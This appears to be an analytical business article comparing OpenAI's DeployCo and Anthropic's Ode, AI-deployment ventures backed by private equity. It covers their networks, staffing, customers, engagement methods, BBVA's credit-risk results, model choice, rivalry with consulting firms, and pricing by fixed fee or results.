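The "hundreds of companies" in Anthropic's network could mean 200 or 900, so DeployCo's network of more than 2,000 businesses might be anywhere from about two to ten times as large.

The 2,000 figure is also less exact than it looks. In April, Capacity (2026), a publication about digital infrastructure, put OpenAI's reach at more than 1,200 companies. The increase probably came from new investors, because the Financial Times named only five that month and OpenAI listed 19 partners in May. But the two figures may not cover the same kind of business. Private-equity sponsors own or are the main backers of their companies, while consulting firms seldom own the companies they advise. MT Newswires, relaying Bloomberg, described the 2,000 as "portfolio companies and clients". If the total includes clients, DeployCo's investors own fewer than 2,000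 businesses, and Value the Markets was wrong to call them all portfolio companies.

Some companies probably belong to both networks, because Goldman backs both ventures. Investors also differ in how much influence they have over the companies they invest in, from full owners who can replace the managers to small shareholders who can offer little more than an introduction.

OpenAI added that its consulting and integration partners work with "many thousands more" organizations. These organizations are the least certain prospects, because a consulting firm that passes a client to DeployCo may lose work it could have done. Axios suggested two reasons why Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey invested anyway. The generous explanation is that they may learn about OpenAI's plans early enough to advise their clients better. The cynical one is that OpenAI may have persuaded them to help pay for their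 own replacement.

Anthropic and OpenAI also reach the same kinds of customers through consulting firms. On May 19 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG signed an alliance that made it Anthropic's preferred partner for private equity, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI put $150 million into a separate network of consulting partners, according to 赵. A portfolio company outside Ode's or DeployCo's network can still get help from a firm that works closely with Anthropic or OpenAI.

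A company in an investor's portfolio does not automatically become a customer. Its owner has to introduce the supplier, and its managers have to agree to a meeting, find a task worth automating and budget for it. They may then choose another supplier, do the work themselves or postpone it until next year. A small manufacturer that is already replacing its accounting software, for example, is quite likely to postpone it.

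By late August, Ode's known clients included Chamberlain Group, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers; the accounting firms Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly; and Sphera, which sells operational software. A month earlier, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers. Both ventures surely had clients they did not name. Taylor called Ode's list of potential customers "immense", according to Parekh. Even so, the businesses known to be working with either venture are a tiny part of that venture's network.

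Neither venture has enough engineers to serve its network. Ode's engineers at Chamberlain work in groups of three. If that is typical, 160 people can handle about 53 projects at once. OpenAI's in-house teams usually have one to five engineers and stay with a customer for a few months to several years. If DeployCo had 300 engineers in groups of three and each project took six months, it could serve 200 companies a year, so reaching 2,000 would take ten years.

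DeployCo has too few engineers for its larger network to bring it more work soon, because a few hundred companies can already supply more projects than either venture could finish. The larger network gives DeployCo more projects to choose from, and it will matter more if the company uses its money to hire several thousand engineers.

The table gives the main figures with the date of the announcement or report behind each one.

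| Measure | DeployCo | Anthropic's venture (Ode from July) |
|---|---|---|
| Money from outside investors | More than $4 billion (May 11) | About $1.2 billion, calculated from reports (May) |
| AI company's own contribution | $500 million, probably in shares, with an option to add $1 billion (April 22) | About $300 million (May 3) |
| Valuation | $10 billion before new money, $14 billion after (May 11) | Not disclosed (May) |
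| Ownership | OpenAI has a majority (May 11) | Anthropic has a minority (May) |
| First acquisition | Tomoro, about 150 people (agreed May 11) | Fractional AI, headcount not reported (May 21) |
| Second acquisition | Northslope, headcount not reported (agreed July 8) | Casper Studios, about a dozen consultants (August 20) |
| Engineers | Hundreds (July 31) | Roughly 160 (August 26) |
| Businesses in the partners' networks | More than 2,000 (May 11) | Hundreds (May 4) |

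## What the two ventures set out to do for customers

Anthropic designed its venture for mid-sized companies. OpenAI set no size limit for DeployCo's customers and described them by how difficult their problems were. Each venture's customers so far fit these descriptions only loosely.

### Mid-sized companies and large ones

In May, Anthropic left the world's largest enterprises to consulting firms and systems integrators, and gave community banks and regional health systems as examples of the new firm's customers. OpenAI wrote of "organizations working on complex problems in demanding environments" and said its partners' businesses came in many sizes. American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI* interpreted OpenAI's description to mean large organizations.

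The best account of Ode's customers is The Information's November report on the company's pricing, which Le Fil IA summarizes in French in *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). According to this summary, Ode has several dozen clients. About half are portfolio companies of its investors, including at least six of Blackstone's, and the rest are outside businesses. AI software writes Le Fil IA's articles and no person reads them before publication, so the summary may contain small errors.

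Ode already serves clients well beyond its owners' portfolio companies. In the joint release, Jon Gray of Blackstone had promised that it would serve businesses "in our portfolio and beyond". In August, Parekh relayed a plan to sell far outside private equity. Some of the outside clients may have come with Fractional AI, which had its own customers before Ode's backers bought it.

The clients differ from Anthropic's examples in other ways. Half of them are in software and business services (or half of the outside clients, since the French wording is ambiguous). None of the clients named so far is a community bank or a regional health system, although Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, is a manufacturer. Baker Tilly is one of the ten largest accounting firms in the United States, so "mid-sized" describes it only loosely.

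Another client, LogicGate, sells software for managing risk and compliance. It employs programmers, yet it paid Ode a few million dollars to build an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps. Programmers who have never built anything on a language model may still want help with their first attempt. LogicGate's purchase therefore weakens one possible explanation for Thoma Bravo's refusal to invest in either venture, that software companies need only direct access to a model.

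DeployCo's customers are harder to describe because so few are public. Conservice, the TPG-owned company that manages utility bills, is the sort of customer Anthropic said it wanted. But OpenAI also offers DeployCo's engineers through its Enterprise Frontier Program. The program's examples are problems few mid-sized companies have: a bank's back office that handles hundreds of millions of events a year, paperwork for drug approvals around the world, and a global call-center system.

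Anthropic also works directly with some of the largest customers instead of leaving them all to consulting firms. *How Anthropic's engineers turn ideas into AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026), an article from December, describes how the company's own forward deployed engineers get agents into use at large enterprises. So Ode seems to concentrate on smaller customers than DeployCo, but Anthropic as a whole is pursuing the same large companies as OpenAI.

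### The steps of an engagement

Both companies outlined a typical project in May. The table adds what later sources say about handing the work over.

| Step | Anthropic's venture | DeployCo |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A small team works with the customer to find where Claude would help most | A short study of where AI would create the most value |
| Choice of workflows | No procedure given | Engineers pick a few priorities with the customer's leaders and operating teams |
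| Building | The venture's engineers and Anthropic's develop systems for that customer | Engineers work inside the organization and connect OpenAI's models to its data, tools and controls |
| Testing | No procedure given | Part of the work before a system goes into use |
| Handover | Most clients own the software (Le Fil IA) | The customer's team gets "repeatable patterns" to own and extend (OpenAI) |
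| Support | Long-term, with no period stated | Systems meant to improve as new models arrive, with no period stated |

Anthropic illustrated its outline with a hypothetical network of physician practices. Clinicians there spend hours a day on notes, medical coding, compliance reviews and prior authorizations, the approvals an insurer requires before paying for some treatments. The engineers would first meet with clinicians and IT staff, then build tools that fit the way they already work. Anthropic did not estimate how much time the tools would save.

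It also did not cover the later steps. Suppose, for example, the practices choose prior authorizations. The engineers take 500 requests from last spring, have Claude redraft each one from the patient's record, and compare the drafts with what the staff sent and how the insurer answered. In 60 cases the draft leaves out a test result the insurer wanted. The engineers fix this and run all 500 again. One clinic then tries the tool, with a nurse reading every draft before it goes out. Before the engineers leave, they have to settle who will update the tool when an insurer changes its form, because the practices may have nobody who can.

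Anthropic's in-house engineers generally start by taking in proposals for uses, then design the agent, run evaluations (tests of how well it does the job) and get the customer's sign-off before it goes into production. Ode's staff work alongside them and probably do much the same.

*Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises*, OpenAI's page about DeployCo, gives an example of testing. OpenAI's engineers built a system for the tractor maker John Deere that gives farmers recommendations during planting season. They went through hundreds of real cases with people who knew farming, built a way to measure the system's accuracy, and improved the system over several rounds. OpenAI reports that farmers cut their use of chemicals by "up to 70%", but that is the best case and the average could be far lower.

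The two methods hardly differ, except that OpenAI promises that DeployCo's engineers will build with its coming models in mind, which Anthropic's outline does not include. For example, if a model reads invoices well but makes mistakes with handwritten notes, an engineer who expects the next version to fix this can design the system so that notes can be added later, instead of writing special software for them. This is useful if the next model arrives on time and does what the engineer expected.

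### BBVA's credit-risk tool

The most specific result connected with DeployCo comes from the Spanish bank BBVA, one of its founding partners. 赵 relays it from the Wall Street Journal's July report on DeployCo. BBVA's risk staff had spent months on an AI application for analyzing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer came to help. The engineer showed them a different way to build it, which included AI agents that check other agents' work. Fran Martínez López, who leads the transformation of BBVA's risk department, said the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

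OpenAI's own engineers did this work, not DeployCo's, so the result is fair evidence about the method DeployCo inherited, but not about how well DeployCo carries it out.

An accuracy of 60% means 400 errors in 1,000 cases and an accuracy of 80% means 200, so the tool's errors fell by at least half. At 80%, it would still get one case in five wrong, and a credit analyst would have to check every answer unless the tool can flag the doubtful ones.

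It is also unclear what task the 80% accuracy refers to. The tool might predict which borrowers will fail to repay, find the right figures in a company's accounts, or reach the same rating as an experienced analyst. For predicting defaults, 80% could be a poor score. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers default, a program that always answers "will repay" is right 95% of the time but useless to the bank. An 80% score could be impressive if the task was extracting figures from badly scanned accounts in several languages.

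BBVA may have had something like the second task in mind. In an older article, OpenAI describes Credit Analysis Pro, a tool BBVA's staff made to gather information from many sources for credit-risk analysts. But nothing published connects it with the tool in the Journal's report.

Several other facts would help in judging the result:

- how often BBVA's analysts are right on the same cases
- how many cases the bank used for the test, and whether the engineers had already seen them
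- whether the bank now uses the tool for real lending
- how much of the gain came from the checking agents, and how much from a newer model or months of further work
- what the checking costs, since every extra agent adds to the bill for the model

BBVA is heavily invested in its relationship with OpenAI, although López has no obvious reason to invent the numbers. The bank has a stake in DeployCo and, according to OpenAI, is rolling out ChatGPT to all 120,000 employees under a program that also covers risk analysis. OpenAI uses BBVA as a case study on its DeployCo page but mentions only that wider program, not the credit tool or its accuracy.

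BBVA is also an unusual bank. Gilles Ubaghs of the research firm Datos Insights told American Banker that BBVA's role in designing DeployCo's services would be critical to winning over other financial institutions. But he also called it "a serial innovator" that people expect to be first with any new technology, and questioned how much its example would sway others. A community bank with no AI project of its own would start much further back than BBVA's risk staff did.

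### Whose models the engineers use

Ode calls itself "Claude-first", but its engineers can also use rivals' models. "Model selection matters, but it's not where the majority of calories are spent," its technology chief, Eddie Siegel, said in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation*. He compared it to picking a programming language.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any rule on whether DeployCo's engineers may use other companies' models. Its launch announcement twice describes their work as connecting "OpenAI models" to a customer's systems and never mentions other companies' models. DeployCo most likely builds on OpenAI's models unless a customer insists on something different. But the wording is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic's May announcement also mentioned only Claude, and Ode turned out to be more flexible. TPG's assurance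 that its companies may use other AI providers doesn't settle the question either, because a company could be free to buy Claude elsewhere even if DeployCo's engineers refuse to install it.

Ode's flexibility may also matter less in practice than it seems to. Ode bought Casper Studios in August to get better at building add-ons and connections within Anthropic's products, according to CRN. Engineers who work with those products every day will tend to conclude that Claude is right for the job.

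An adviser's close ties to a model maker have some benefits for the customer. The adviser's engineers can ask the people who built the model why it keeps misreading a certain kind of invoice, and they hear early about changes that might break a system. They have also seen the same model fail elsewhere. For a company with one IT person, this may be more useful than neutral advice about models it will never try.

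The obvious risk is biased advice. Suppose a plumbing wholesaler could run its order system on Claude for $40,000 a year or on a rival's model for $25,000, with equally good results. An independent consultant would lose nothing by recommending the cheaper model, but one who works for Anthropic would cost it $40,000 a year in sales by doing so. That consultant also has little reason to point out that a simple program without AI could handle half the orders. The conflict of interest should be stronger at DeployCo than at Ode, because OpenAI controls DeployCo.

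Most of Ode's clients own the software it builds for them, and can keep using it or even sell it without paying royalties. Le Fil IA reports that Anthropic's in-house engineers instead try to keep ownership of what they build and license it to the customer, a condition some companies have refused. In this respect, Ode's terms make it easier for customers to leave than Anthropic's own terms do.

Even if the wholesaler owns the code, switching models takes work, because engineers will have tuned the instructions and checks to how one model behaves. The wholesaler should therefore also keep the test cases, such as last month's orders with the correct answers. It could then try a rival's model on them in a few days and see how many orders go wrong, instead of finding out on live orders.

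DeployCo's ownership terms aren't public. The phrase "patterns your team can own" could refer to the code or just a way of working. Joint ownership of new products, part of the plan in March, would give customers less freedom than Ode's clients have. OpenAI also says its engineers look for solutions that recur across customers and turn them into products. A customer benefits from what the engineers learned at other companies, but what they learn from that customer may later help its competitors.

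### Partners and competitors of the consulting firms

Both companies say they are working with consulting firms. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey invested in DeployCo, and Ode belongs to Anthropic's partner network. In July, Hellman & Friedman quoted Garvan Doyle, who leads Anthropic's forward deployed engineers in the Americas, as saying it was "adding to" that network.

There are practical reasons to believe them. At a big company, somebody has to get the model to work and also persuade 5,000 people to change how they do their jobs. Vikas Taneja of Boston Consulting Group told the Journal that consultants' main strength is persuading people to make that change. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said AI companies lack direct access to boards and top executives and can't discuss a wider business transformation with them in depth. OpenAI disputed this and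 said it often talks to boards about AI strategy.

Chandrasekaran's objection is weaker for the customers the two ventures were set up to reach. Blackstone can get the companies it owns to consider Ode without McKinsey's help. Consultants have more to offer at a listed multinational, which has no such owner.

The competing interpretation is that the ventures will take work from the consultants. Axios wrote in July that AI companies were starting to do what businesses had traditionally left to consulting firms. According to *The billable hour has a Claude Code problem* (Neely, 2026), Siegel later gave the example, on a December 4 podcast, of a job Ode took over from a firm that had assigned more than 30 people to it. For a long time, Ode's teams consisted of two engineers and a part-time product manager.

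Neely notes that Siegel has every reason to like this comparison. As Neely reports it, Siegel doesn't name the other firm or show that Ode took on all the work those 30 people were doing. Some of them may have been training staff or cleaning up data. Still, even if Ode needed three such teams, it would have replaced 30 people with fewer than ten.

Siegel also argued, independently of Ode's example, that if Claude Code halves the hours in a project, a consulting firm that bills by the hour must find twice as much work to earn the same amount. At $200 an hour, a project that drops from 10,000 hours to 5,000 brings in $1 million instead of $2 million, even if neither Ode nor DeployCo competes for the client. The firm could charge a fixed price and keep the savings, but only until a competitor with the same tool offers a lower price.

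This threat comes from the AI tools themselves, and for now it is probably bigger than the threat from the two ventures, which have too few engineers to take much of the consultants' business. Channel Insider's *OpenAI DeployCo Expands Enterprise AI Services Push* also says there is plenty of room for other firms, because so few teams know how to do this work, though a model maker's involvement shifts the balance somewhat. Deloitte and Accenture have built their own engineering teams to compete. In October, Anthropic announced a $100 million program to train 10,000 deployment engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027. This suggests that it does not want Ode to replace the partners, although customers who train their own engineers will need fewer consultants.

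At the largest companies, consultants will probably keep planning the changes and managing the people, while engineers from OpenAI or Anthropic do the hardest technical work. Consultants who mainly build software for mid-sized companies are at greater risk, especially from Ode. Investing in DeployCo won't make up for lost contracts, since its 19 partners together hold only about 29% of it.

### Fixed fees and payment for results

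Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee for building and launching a tool. Fewer than 10% also pay a performance bonus, a share Ode wants to raise, according to Le Fil IA. Some of Ode's leaders had first suggested investing in clients to share in their gains. Blackstone's staff rejected this and preferred bonuses, usually tied to profit targets for one division of a company. Yet all of Blackstone's own companies that use Ode, including the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman, pay fixed fees.

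An offer that Siegel described on the podcast shows one reason bonuses are rare. A client was paying about a dollar to process each document, and Ode expected to cut that to around eight cents. Ode proposed a flat fee plus a share of any savings below twenty cents. If the client handled a million documents a year (the real number isn't public), its processing costs would fall from $1 million to $80,000. The client would keep the first $800,000 of savings, and Ode would take a share of the remaining $120,000. The client refused because it expected Ode to succeed and wanted to keep all the savings.

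This decision made sense for the client but was awkward for Ode. A client that doubted the eight cents would have had less reason to refuse, since it would pay extra only if its doubts proved wrong. Bonuses may therefore appeal most to clients whose projects are least likely to work. Ode could counter this by charging a much lower flat fee to clients who accept a bonus, but it would then lose money on every project that failed.

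Measuring the result is difficult too. According to Le Fil IA, LogicGate's agent cut the time it takes to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or less, the clearest before-and-after figure for an Ode client since September. LogicGate planned to start selling the agent publicly at the end of November. LogicGate paid a fixed fee. A bonus for each day saved would have required both sides to agree first that 120 days was the right starting point. Large customers usually take longer to set up than small ones, so a few months of small customers could lower the average without Ode's help.

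Profit targets depend even less on the engineers' work. A wholesaler's profits may rise because a building boom doubles its orders, or fall because its largest customer goes bankrupt, while the AI system does the same job. Ode therefore negotiates its bonuses after the client has signed, once an exploratory phase has produced some data. This gives both sides better numbers, but a client that has already hired Ode has less reason to agree to a bonus.

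Siegel mentioned two more obstacles: engineers build for months before there is anything to measure, and some customers barely use what they get. If a clinic's nurses ignore a tool that works, Ode will say it did its part when the clinic complains that it has gained nothing. Such disputes are likely to be common, since many companies can't tell what AI has done for them. American Banker reported on a survey from early 2026 by the research firm IDC, in which only half of organizations could point to any measurable value from their AI spending.

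Results are easier to charge for when the task is small and easy to count. In August, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI was letting some major customers pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a customer-support request. A company can count those requests and knows what it used to pay a person to answer one. But this is a way of selling OpenAI's models, and the report doesn't connect it with DeployCo's engineering work.

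Hyde, a competitor backed by the investment firms General Catalyst and Bain Capital Ventures, has gone further than Ode. It sends two engineers for about four weeks, charges a recurring fee for its software platform, and ties nearly half of its contract revenue to results such as a target for car sales. Car sales also depend on interest rates and the weather, so either Hyde's customers accept a rough measure of its work or Hyde has taken on considerable risk. Its chief executive told The Information that demand had roughly doubled in each of the previous three months.

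DeployCo has not published its prices, and no before-and-after figures from its own projects appear to have come out since September. If it takes a share of the revenue from its customers' new products, as planned in March, it will face the same questions about measurement as Ode.
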